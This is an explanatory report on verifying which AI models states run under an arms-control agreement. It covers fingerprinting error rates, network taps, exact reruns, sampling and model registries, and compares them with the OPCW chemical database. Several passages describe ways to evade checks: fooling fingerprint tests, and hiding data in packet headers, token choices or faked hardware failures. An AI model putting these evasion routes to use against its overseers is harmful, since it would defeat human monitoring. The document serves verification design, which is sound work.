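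An accused state could also use the method to defend itself. The first round of shuffling gives a p-value, which averaged more than 0.85 when none of the candidates was an ancestor and almost zero when one was. Qiu and colleagues propose treating a high p-value as evidence of innocence but, as with the weight tests, it can't rule out a link.

Screening many systems can also produce more false alarms than correct flags if few of the systems descend from a prohibited model. Suppose a Verifier tests 10,000 AI systems, of which 10 are descendants. If the test detects 95 percent of descendants and raises false alarms on 1 percent of other systems, it will correctly flag 9 or 10 systems and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 9,990. Only about 9 percent of the roughly 109 flags will be correct.

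In general, if a share p of the systems are in violation, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When violations are rare, the result depends mostly on f. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent in this example would add half a correct flag. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
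|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

The published experiments are too small to establish the lower false-alarm rates. In the Stemma comparison, 1 percent of the unrelated pairs is six pairs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester would need about 3,000 independent comparisons without a false alarm. There may not be enough independently trained models to provide them, since most public models descend from a few families.

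A second test can remove most of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 9 of the correct flags and 1 of the false ones, so 90 percent of the confirmed flags will be right. But two tests that both rely on answers may well make the same mistakes, so comparing the models' weights would be a better second test, if the Prover allows it.

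The same test is far more convincing when the Verifier already has reason for suspicion. If other intelligence put the chance that a particular data centre was running a prohibited model at 50 percent, a match would raise it to about 99 percent. An agreement could therefore use these tests to follow up specific leads and avoid treating a match from mass screening as proof.

### A rival state as the operator

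All these error rates come from systems whose operators weren't trying to defeat the test. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that ten recent fingerprinting schemes were unreliable against a host determined to evade them. If evasion cut the detection rate in the example above from 95 to 17 percent, the test would still raise about 100 false flags but only one or two correct ones.

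Copyright owners can tolerate some evasion, because a company that catches half of the people who copy its model still recovers some money and deters others. A state can tolerate less, because the one prohibited model it misses may be the only one that mattered. A company can also treat a match as a lead and ask a court to order the other side to hand over its records. No court can reliably do this to a rival state, so the match might be the only evidence for an accusation, and a false match could destroy the agreement.

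The designers also assume that the opponent's motive is financial. *One Token Is Enough* considers a provider who substitutes a cheaper model to save money, and Yao and Juarez assume that a cheat won't spend more than it would cost to run the certified model. A state hiding a military model would be willing to spend more. It could run the approved model just to answer inspectors' questions, or keep the forbidden model off any service that outsiders can query.

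LLMPrint needs the reference model's weights to construct its questions, and Stemma needs the model's probabilities. A company protecting its own model has both, as does anyone whose reference model is free to download. But if the Prover developed the prohibited model in secret, the Verifier has neither and can't build the test. The neutral data centre in the Oxford Martin scheme could prepare the questions, provided the Prover had submitted the model there.

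Designers often try to prevent evasion by keeping details of the test secret. In AuthPrint, the operator doesn't know which pixels the verifier picked. Yao and Juarez altered other models' images to try to make them pass, but none did. The same attack always succeeded against two detectors without secret pixels. They acknowledge that it would probably work on AuthPrint too if the operator learned the detector's details.

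Hu and colleagues measured how much secrecy matters for LLMPrint. They took descendants of Llama 3 that the test had recognised and modified them to avoid recognition. When the attacker knew only the general idea of the method, LLMPrint still recognised 97 percent of them. That fell to 17 percent when the attacker knew everything except the pairs of words, and to zero when the attacker had the questions. Hu and colleagues describe the middle case as unrealistically generous to the attacker, but their paper includes the opening request and the default settings, so a state could learn that much by reading it. A Verifier would have to change both and keep the changes secret.

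The operator also sees every question when the Verifier asks it, so no question stays secret after its first use. Fresh questions for each inspection would solve this and take little computing by a state's standards, since a set of 300 takes about 60 hours on one chip for a small model. Stemma's questions come from a public exam, and Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing them from private collections instead. They did not test Stemma against an opponent trying to evade it.

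*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) presents a planted fingerprint designed to be harder to remove. It survived every attack its designers tried, including further training and software that rephrased the model's answers. But like any planted fingerprint, it can't help a Verifier who has no control over the training.

A dishonest accuser can abuse these tests too. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that with many existing methods, an accuser can pick questions that make an independent model look like a copy. It proposes requiring the answers to match a specific signature, rather than merely resemble the accuser's model. As a simpler safeguard, two states could also agree that no accusation counts until a neutral laboratory has put the accuser's questions to a range of unrelated models and checked how many of them also match.

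Richardeau and colleagues accept that their test works only on honest operators, and compare it to a licence plate. Criminals can forge plates, but forgery takes effort and carries risk, and plates remain useful for the great majority of cars. The comparison is fair for ordinary regulation, where most companies would rather comply than cheat. However, a police officer who doubts a plate can stop the car and read the number stamped on its chassis, while a Verifier who doubts a model's answers needs the Prover's permission to examine the weights. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement. An agreement could follow that advice by specifying what happens after a match, such as a right to compare the weights in a neutral facility within a set number of days.

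## Checking which model a data centre ran

An operator that recognises the Verifier's questions can treat them differently from other requests. This would be harder to do with a year of ordinary traffic if the operator had to commit to a record of that traffic before learning which parts the Verifier would check. The Verifier could then pick a few thousand real requests, rerun them on the approved model on a trusted machine, and check whether the answers match.

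A series of comparisons would link a model's registered digest to the work a data centre did. Devices on the data centre's cables hash all traffic in and out. When the Verifier picks one of those digests, the Prover has to produce the request and answer behind it and say which model it used. A secure facility then checks that the request and answer match the traffic digest, that the model's weights match the registered digest, and that running the model on the request produces the answer.

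### Hashing the traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a design for the hashing devices in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their "fingerprint" is a digest of network traffic, so it identifies messages rather than a model. A data centre that ran a single model all year would still produce new fingerprints every second.

The design uses network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep timestamped evidence of trades. Cankaya and colleagues would tap every link between the data centre and the outside world, at a point where the data centre has already decrypted incoming traffic. The device hashes the contents of packets, the small units of data that networks carry, and sends only the resulting hashes to the Verifier. The Prover stores the original data.

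Suppose each digest covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token, the piece of text a model produces at each step. If one answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70, the first digest covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next digest covers the other 40. The Prover keeps an index of which digests cover which tokens. If the Verifier challenges the first digest, the Prover sends both requests and both answers to the facility, which rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the digest the Verifier holds.

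Much of a data centre's traffic, such as engineers logging in and machines loading files, has nothing to do with answering requests. The Prover could publish a list of labels showing which digests cover an answer and which cover a file transfer. Cankaya suggests this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Without labels, the Verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure it got a complete answer. The Prover could label traffic falsely, but the facility would discover this when it opened the data.

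### A device that neither side has to trust

The Verifier worries that a tap will miss something, and the Prover worries that it will leak secrets. Building a chip that both sides trust is very hard, so Cankaya and colleagues let each side check the other's equipment. An optical splitter sends the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends the Verifier. The Prover computes the same digests from its own copy of the traffic and can see that nothing else went out. The splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres and contains no electronics, so inspectors from both states can examine it.

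The Prover might also hide messages in the packets' headers, which contain numbers the sender can choose. If it used port number 5000 to mean 0 and 5001 to mean 1, 1,000 connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The device therefore overwrites these numbers with random ones. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send signals through their timing.

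Digests can leak secrets too if they cover too little data. If each digest covered a single token surrounded by predictable data, the Verifier could hash every token in the model's vocabulary, about 200,000 in all, and read every answer by comparing the hashes with the digests. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would make the contents infeasible to recover.

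All of this depends on data leaving the building only through the tapped cables. Radio signals, power lines and heat can also carry data, so the design needs guards, sensors and inspections that it doesn't provide. It also doesn't restrict incoming data.

Storing a data centre's output would be affordable. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 gigabytes a second if it wrapped every token in 200 bytes of formatting, as chat services often do. A year of output would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives at early 2026 prices, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Packing the data more efficiently could reduce the total by several orders of magnitude.

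Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the traffic in their example. They argue that hardware can close the gap, since other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and a programmable chip costing about $4,000 can hash data four times as fast. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

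### Rerunning a request

The traffic digests prove what the data centre sent, but not which model produced it. To find out, the facility has to run the declared model on the same request, with everything else that influenced the answer, including the operator's standing instructions and the settings. If an agreement approves a model only with particular instructions, the rerun can check those too, because different instructions would usually produce a different answer.

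Language models normally choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. The software derives its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so a rerun with the same seed should give the same answer. It often doesn't, because of the same rounding noise that affects repeated training runs.

The bfloat16 format cannot store 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Hence (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. AI chips keep their running totals in more precise formats, which makes the errors far smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result. That order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip is processing together). Batch size changes from moment to moment with customer demand.

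When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the same request 1,000 times with random sampling turned off.

Their own method prevents one early difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. The Verifier feeds the Prover's whole answer into the approved model and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the Prover's preceding text. This is also several times faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process all the positions at once. With the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens match. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*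 that rounding could change the choice at only about 2 percent of positions.

When a token doesn't match, the size of the disagreement indicates whether rounding could have caused it. In the sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software gives each possible token i a total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. The token with the highest total wins. The Verifier recomputes the totals and subtracts the total of the Prover's token from the highest one. Suppose the Verifier gets 7.302 for "river" and 7.301 for "stream". If the Prover's answer has "stream", the gap is 0.001, and rounding is a plausible explanation. If it has "castle", with a total of 3.1, the gap is 4.2, and rounding is not. The Verifier caps extreme gaps and averages over many tokens.

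Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this average could reveal small departures from the declared set-up. For two models with 8 billion weights, these are roughly the numbers of tokens needed to tell dishonest runs from honest ones almost perfectly:

| Change from the declared set-up | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100 to 500 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Working memory of the conversation rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
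| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand |

The results were weaker for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model when the honest runs came from a mixture of two kinds of chip. The test still detected the 4-bit weights, but could not reliably detect the change in temperature. It could do so when the Verifier used the same chips and software as the Prover. Switching from one honest software package to another also made about as much difference as rounding the working memory, so two states would have to agree in advance which differences to accept.

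The experiments covered rounding, sampling settings and software bugs, but not a lightly fine-tuned copy of the approved model, which a Verifier would also want to detect. Detecting a copy that agreed with the original on nearly every token might require a long sample.

A single suspicious token is weak evidence. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests on the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, about 0.1 percent of correctly produced tokens received the most suspicious possible score. If such tokens occur independently, about 45 percent of correctly produced 600-token answers will contain at least one.

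Tolerance also lets a dishonest Prover leak data. Wherever the Verifier would accept either of two tokens, the Prover can send a hidden bit by choosing between them. Rinberg and colleagues' checks make smuggling out a model's weights this way at least 200 times slower. But Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 busy chips could together still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak remaining in their design.

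### Making the rerun exact

The variation between honest runs looks random mainly because nobody has recorded what caused it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that reruns on NVIDIA chips matched bit for bit when five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- the way the operator divides the model among chips
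- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and logging it takes one whole number per step. Different chips of the same type gave identical results, except for a few models with weights stored as small integers. For those models, the software let parallel parts of the chip add to a total in whatever order they finished. Operators can avoid using that software.

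The Verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round numbers. In one test on part of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It hasn't yet reproduced the calculations of a mixture-of-experts model, the design behind most leading systems, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, because more of its software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

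With exact reruns, the facility no longer needs a threshold. The Prover can hash a set of intermediate values from late in the calculation, and the facility can hash the same values from its rerun and check that the digests match. Even a lightly fine-tuned copy would almost certainly fail, since its different weights would change those values even if the output text stayed the same.

Rounding is then evidence of how the operator ran the model. If the Prover secretly processed extra requests in the same batch, the declared batch size would be wrong and the rerun would usually not match. A wrong batch size can still go undetected, because batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and batches of four and five sometimes gave the same values when it was generating text.

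### How many records to check

The Verifier can't rerun everything, but a random sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If a share f of the records break the rules and the Verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of records break the rules, 5,000 checks have a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent, chance of finding at least one violation. This assumes that the taps captured every record and that each check is reliable. If checks detected only half of the violations examined, the chance would fall to about 92 percent.

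The total number of records hardly matters, so the same 5,000 checks work for a small data centre or a huge one. But a small share of a huge number can still be a lot of cheating. The Cankaya working paper estimates that 200,000 chips would answer about 17 billion requests a day. At that scale, the formula gives:

| Share breaking the rules | Requests breaking the rules each day | Chance of finding one in a day (5,000 checks) | Chance of finding one in 30 days (150,000 checks) |
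|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 million | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.7 million | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 170,000 | 5% | 78% |
| 0.0001% | 17,000 | 0.5% | 14% |

Sampling therefore works well for detecting a forbidden model that serves the public, but poorly for one that serves a small team. A weapons laboratory, for example, might need far fewer than 17,000 answers a day.

The Prover must not be able to predict the sample, or it would keep forbidden work out of it. A Verifier that could choose the sample freely might pick the hours around a military operation to learn about the operation, at least indirectly. The two states could prevent both problems by drawing the sample with the same kind of joint random number that the taps use.

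Rerunning requests needs little computing power. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 5,000 typical requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take on the order of 50 server processors, even with software that imitates the chips.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the secure facility, because they show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One system takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model, so 5,000 proofs a day would occupy about 47 chips. This makes it practical to check a sample of requests, but not every one. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made one that reproduces a chip's rounding exactly.

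### A mismatch with an innocent explanation

The Cankaya working paper combines taps, sampling and reruns into one system. The checks run inside the Prover's own data centre, in a sealed area with at least three small computer clusters. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. Each cluster receives the same data, rebuilds the messages, reruns the request and checks that the model is on the approved list. A result leaves the area only if all the clusters agree, and it normally contains only the digests they checked. Unlike the neutral data centre in the Oxford Martin scheme, this system doesn't require the Prover to send its weights anywhere.

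The clusters can use fast AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer sends the request to the fast chip and compares the chip's output with the answer that the Prover reported. The chip never receives the reported answer, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways for a check to fail:

- The Prover can't supply the data, or the data doesn't match the traffic digest. The Prover has failed the challenge.
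- The data matches the traffic digest, but the rerun gives a different answer. The Prover may have used another model or logged the wrong settings, or something may have malfunctioned.
- The three clusters disagree. Nothing leaves the area, and an investigation begins.

Data can go missing for innocent reasons, such as drive failure. The data in the earlier example would fill 45,000 hard drives, and if 1 percent of them failed each year, the Prover would lose 450 drives a year. An agreement could require two copies of everything, so that the Prover could not blame missing data on a broken drive.

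A failed rerun is harder to interpret because it doesn't always mean the Prover cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, or the checking software can mishandle an unusual case. If the Verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the Prover can pass off violations as faults. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

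Suppose trials showed that 2 in every 10,000 honest checks failed because of faults. With 5,000 checks a day, the Verifier would expect one such failure a day. A Prover who broke the rules in 0.1 percent of records would add about five more. If the Verifier made an accusation only after six or more failures in a day, faults alone would trigger one about once in 1,700 days. But the Verifier would reach that threshold on only about 55 percent of the days when the Prover was cheating, even though 99.3 percent of the daily samples would contain a violation. Adding up a week's results would make cheating much easier to detect, because the Verifier would expect about 7 failures from an honest Prover and about 42 from this one. A Prover who broke the rules in only 0.01 percent of records would add half a failure a day, which would take much longer to notice.

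The facility can also investigate each failure. If a fault occurred during the check, repeating the check should give a match. If the Prover logged the wrong software version, many records should fail together and then match once the facility tries the right version. An answer from a forbidden model should keep failing whatever settings the facility tries. An answer affected by a one-off fault in the original run would also keep failing, so the facility would have to check other records from the same chip and period.

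Cankaya calls for trials to learn which faults are typical. The paper also calls for an agreed procedure in which the Prover discloses more at each stage until the two sides can tell whether error or malice caused the failure, but leaves the details open. It proposes a limit on faults as well, because a deliberate mismatch from the Verifier's cluster could carry a secret bit out of the sealed area.

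### Work that never leaves the building

Rerunning a sample can show that the approved model produced the answers that went out, but not that the data centre did nothing else. A forbidden model could run on spare chips and write code that never left the data centre, or produce a result short enough to smuggle out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a Prover with 200,000 chips could send about a kilobit a day just by choosing when to fake hardware failures. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take millions of years, but a short sentence could be sent in a day.

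One remedy is to account for the chips' time. If the declared work would have kept the chips busy for only 60 percent of the day, the Prover has to explain the other 40 percent. Exact reruns make this accounting more reliable because they can confirm the batch size and the software, which determine how long the work took. The timed memory challenge could give separate evidence of what the chips held.

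The Verifier could also tap the cables between chips inside the data centre. These carry far more data than the outside links, and most of it is intermediate numbers that are hard to interpret without a record of the computation. Monitoring a training run would require either these internal taps or a sealed perimeter around all the chips involved.

### Amodo Design and Lucid Computing

The engineering company Amodo Design is working on the hardware for some of these checks. According to the Cankaya working paper, Amodo has compared the reliability, added delay and signal loss of several kinds of network tap. It is now studying whether simple optical splitters can work on the fastest links in a data centre, which send 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. The results will help determine whether taps inside the data centre are affordable or the Verifier will have to rely on taps at its edge.

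Amodo has also run early experiments on wiping memory. Like the test by Monfared and colleagues, the method uses random data and timed challenges, but it fills the whole memory, so a machine that passes has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. A Verifier could therefore use the method occasionally, for example before a pod starts work on an approved model, but not while the pod is serving customers.

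Lucid Computing sells businesses a related kind of evidence, using hardware attestation to show where an AI model ran. A cloud company may promise in a contract that a customer's data will stay in the European Union, for example, but the contract doesn't show which chips processed the data. Lucid has fifteen employees and closed a $13 million seed round on November 4, 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

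A Verifier would also want to know where the model ran, since running an approved model in an undeclared building is a problem too. But proof of location doesn't identify the model unless the attestation also covers a digest of the weights. A business can reasonably trust a chip's maker and the key inside the chip, but for a rival state that key is the weak point, and network taps and reruns are meant to avoid relying on it.

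## What a database of known models must contain

Most of the checks described so far end by comparing a new result with an earlier record. The result might be a digest reported by a chip or a facility's score for a suspect model's weights. A reference database stores the earlier records, which consist of identifying data and test results for known models.

Harack and colleagues outline such a database, which they call a model registry, in a single paragraph of their appendices. A model's entry could contain its fingerprint, its creator's name, the evaluations run on it and their results, and the total computation used to train it. Inspectors could use the registry to recognise a model that turns up later and see how it has been tested. Harack and colleagues leave open how to build the database and where to keep it.

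*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a much fuller version for domestic regulation. Developers would register powerful models with their own government before public release. In the paper's example, a model must be registered if its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens of data, or if it uses at least 10¹² weights while running. The computing threshold drops to 10²³ operations for models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons.

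| Field | Harack and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Yes | No |
| Developer | Name | Name, legal form, address and emergency contact |
| Ancestors | Only through the computing total | Only through a "model family" |
| Training computation | Total, including earlier models used as inputs | Original training plus later training, accurate to 10 percent |
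| Evaluations | Tests and results | Whatever tests the developer chose to run, with results |
| Size, data and architecture | Not mentioned | Yes, in outline |

The lack of a digest weakens McKernon and colleagues' main means of enforcement, which would require businesses to check that the models they use are registered, by searching a public website or looking for a certificate. A supplier could obtain a certificate for one file and deliver another under the same name. If the entry included a digest, a business that held the file could check the file against it, and a Verifier could compare the digest with what a chip reports.

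Both proposals also need a better record of each model's ancestry. Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and another trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. Neither company has crossed the threshold, but the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The database has to link each entry to its parents, preferably by digest, so that its users can calculate this total. The links also prevent double counting. If two companies each add 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to the original 8 × 10²⁵ model and a third company merges the results, the merged model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Adding the totals for the two companies' models would give 1.9 × 10²⁶, because it counts the parent twice.

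To make a test result useful, the entry should give the digest of the file tested, the date, the test version, and the instructions and filters in place. It should also have room for later results. Harack and colleagues point out that users keep discovering a model's abilities for months after its release, so a test shows only the least that the model can do.

### What each method has to store

Suppose two states have 500 models between them, each with 20 versions, and operators run every version in six number formats. Twenty versions per model is a reasonable assumption. McKernon and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least fifty.

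Exact matching needs a digest for every permitted file, which makes 500 × 20 × 6 = 60,000 entries. At 32 bytes each, the digests fill about 2 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph taken on a phone. Resemblance matching needs more data:

| What the database stores | Size per file | Size for 60,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest | 32 bytes | 1.9 megabytes |
| The 4,096 weight statistics used by SELF | 16 kilobytes | 1 gigabyte |
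| First token of the answers to 100,000 questions | 400 kilobytes | 24 gigabytes |
| Full copy, averaging 1 terabyte | 1 terabyte | 60 petabytes |

Resemblance matching needs fewer entries than the middle rows show, because a good test recognises rounded and fine-tuned copies without a separate entry for each. One reference per original model might be enough, which would reduce 60,000 entries to 500.

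Resemblance data is useless without a threshold, so the entry should record the threshold, the known error rates, the models testers used to measure those rates, and the software and settings. With the method of Qiu and colleagues, the result can also depend heavily on the other models in the database, because the method compares the candidates with one another. If every candidate were an equally close relative of the suspect, none would stand out, and the method would usually identify no source. With only one candidate, there is nothing to compare. A database for this method must therefore include many models that are not under suspicion, and testers must report which edition of the database they used.

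Reliable records of ancestry would also make error rates easier to measure. Qiu and colleagues had to leave out models whose makers had not published explicit links to a parent. Only 13 of the models they collected had three known ancestors, too few to test separately.

Recorded answers are also limited to questions somebody has already asked. Each inspection needs new questions, so somebody must be able to run the reference model again to prepare and answer them. LLMPrint took 60 hours of chip time to do this preparation for a small model. At that rate, preparing one set of questions for each of 500 such models would take 30,000 hours, or about twelve and a half days on 100 chips.

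The simplest solution is to keep copies of the models. Storage is cheap enough, since 60 petabytes would cost about €1.1 million at the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues used for data-centre traffic. The main obstacle is security, because a thief who broke into the archive could steal every important model in both countries. Developers could instead keep the copies themselves and be obliged to produce any of them at a neutral facility on request. The database would then hold only each model's digest, to check that the developer had produced the right file. An agreement would have to treat a lost copy as a breach, because developers would otherwise tend to lose models they did not want examined.

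### Approved lists and prohibited lists

Digests work well for an approved list, which names the only models allowed to run. If a cheat alters an approved model, the Verifier doesn't have to work out how, because the altered copy falls under the agreement's policy on unknown models. An honest operator's unregistered update does too, but the operator can fix that by registering the file.

Digests don't work for a list of prohibited models, because flipping a single bit of a model changes its digest, and the model no longer matches the list. Adding the altered versions to the list isn't feasible. A 1-terabyte model has 8 trillion bits, so there are 8 trillion ways to flip one bit and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to flip two. The digests of the one-bit variants alone would fill 256 terabytes for each prohibited model of that size.

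A prohibited list needs resemblance data, even though matches based on resemblance are uncertain. An approved list should not rely on resemblance, because a copy of an approved model with its refusals removed might resemble the original closely enough to pass.

Administrators would also fill the two lists in different ways. Developers who want to run a model have a reason to submit it for approval, but nobody has a reason to submit a model for prohibition. The administrators could obtain reference data for a prohibited model if it was free to download or had failed the approval tests. They should therefore record each submitted model's weight statistics and answers before the developer learns the result, since a developer whose model has failed may stop cooperating.

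An agreement could use both lists. The hardware would check digests against the approved list each time it loaded a model. When a developer submitted a new model, the neutral facility would compare it with the prohibited models to see whether it descended from one of them. A false alarm at that stage would delay an approval, which is much less serious than accusing a state of running a prohibited model.

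### Registers in China and the European Union

Governments already keep registers of AI products, but for other purposes. China announced its register in 2021, in rules on recommendation algorithms, and extended it in 2022 and 2023. As McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, the register covers algorithms that generate content or can influence public opinion. Within 10 days of release, providers must file basic data such as their name, the field of application and a report assessing their own product. Its main aim is to manage the effects of generative AI on public opinion.

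The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing or education. Providers of high-risk systems must register basic contact information, and McKernon and colleagues compare the resulting register to a contact directory. Developers of general-purpose models must document details including the architecture and the number of weights. They keep this file themselves and must give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

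Neither set of requirements includes a digest of the weights, weight statistics or a set of reference answers. The European documentation comes closest to identifying a model technically, because it describes the architecture and the number of weights. A model with 14 billion weights can't be one that the file describes as having 70 billion. But the description can't confirm a match, because a fine-tuned copy usually has the same architecture and number of weights as the original.

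The Chinese register is tied to products offered to the public, as are McKernon and colleagues' rules, which exempt models that a developer uses only internally. An agreement between states would have to cover internal models too, because a military or a laboratory may never release its most powerful models. Both existing systems give a regulator a named company to contact. Adding a digest to the filing would take the company almost no effort and would identify the file that the rest of the paperwork describes.

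### How chemical weapons inspectors admit an entry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, maintains the Central Analytical Database, a reference database that rival states have agreed on. Inspectors use it to identify chemicals in samples. Its entries include mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments that a molecule breaks into, and retention indices, which describe how long a chemical takes to pass through a standard column. Version 28, which the OPCW (2026) announced in January 2026, holds six kinds of data, including infrared and nuclear magnetic resonance measurements.

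A laboratory that wants to add an entry must supply the chemical's structure and details of the instrument and its settings. Under the OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024), at least three evaluators with experience of the technique review the data and comment in writing. They must reach a consensus to accept the data, accept it with minor corrections, reject it or postpone the decision. The evaluators belong to a group of specialists called the Validation Group, which proposes the accepted data to the OPCW's Director-General. The Director-General then asks the Executive Council, a committee of member states, to approve it.

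Some of the technical rules would suit a model database. The Group normally refuses a mass spectrum that comes without a retention index, so inspectors can compare two properties of the chemical. For one type of spectrum, the laboratory must also submit a measurement of a standard substance, usually tributyl phosphate, made under the same conditions. If that measurement looks wrong, the evaluators know there is a problem with the equipment or its settings. A laboratory recording a model's answers could likewise put the same questions to a well-known public model to reveal differences in set-up, such as the extra text that chat software adds.

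The OPCW also has rules for correcting mistakes in its database. Its staff can fix misprints, but new data that differs significantly from an existing entry must go through the full evaluation. If there are several measurements of a chemical, the Group can readily remove a poor one. If the poor measurement is the only one, a laboratory should repeat it as a priority. Removals also go to the Executive Council, which in July 2025 adopted a decision on the OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025).

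The process is slow. The Validation Group usually meets twice a year, and held its 62nd meeting on 2 and 3 September 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. A July 2025 decision (OPCW, 2025) covered data that the Group had forwarded at its meetings in September 2024 and April 2025. The data came out in version 28 in January 2026, 16 months after the first meeting.

### The Novichok agents

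The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex that lists chemicals in schedules, the first of which contains the most toxic agents. According to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020, despite published accusations that Soviet scientists had worked on a newer class of nerve agents, the Novichoks.

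On 4 March 2018, an attacker in Salisbury, England, used one of these agents to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The chemical was not on the schedules. According to Kelle, two Executive Council decisions, from March 2021 and March 2022, added these chemicals to the analytical database, so it apparently lacked them at the time of the attack.

The OPCW identified the chemical anyway. Its team collected its own samples in Britain and sent them to outside laboratories, which confirmed that the molecular structure matched the one Britain had reported. The British government told the *OPCW Executive Council meeting* in April 2018 that all four laboratories had detected the agent. Blum and Mamidanna, of the OPCW's own laboratory, describe the network that does this kind of analysis. It had 21 laboratories when they wrote, and each had to pass regular proficiency tests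 to remain a member. The missing entry made identification harder, but experts could still work out the structure from the sample.

Changing the schedules took much longer. One member state objected during the process, according to the amendment text published by the Government of Canada. The conference of all member states adopted the changes in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. The Director-General's note on the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2021) went to the Council in January 2021. The Council made its decision that March, three years after the attack. It made a second decision, on the *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2022), a year later.

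A list of prohibited models needs a definition that covers derived models as well as the original file. The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with its list of chemicals. Arms Control Today's *Updating the CWC* describes a proposal by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States to add two families of Novichok agents, one of which included A-234, the agent reportedly used in Salisbury. If the proposal had listed only individual molecules, a chemist could have avoided the list by changing a side branch of the molecule.

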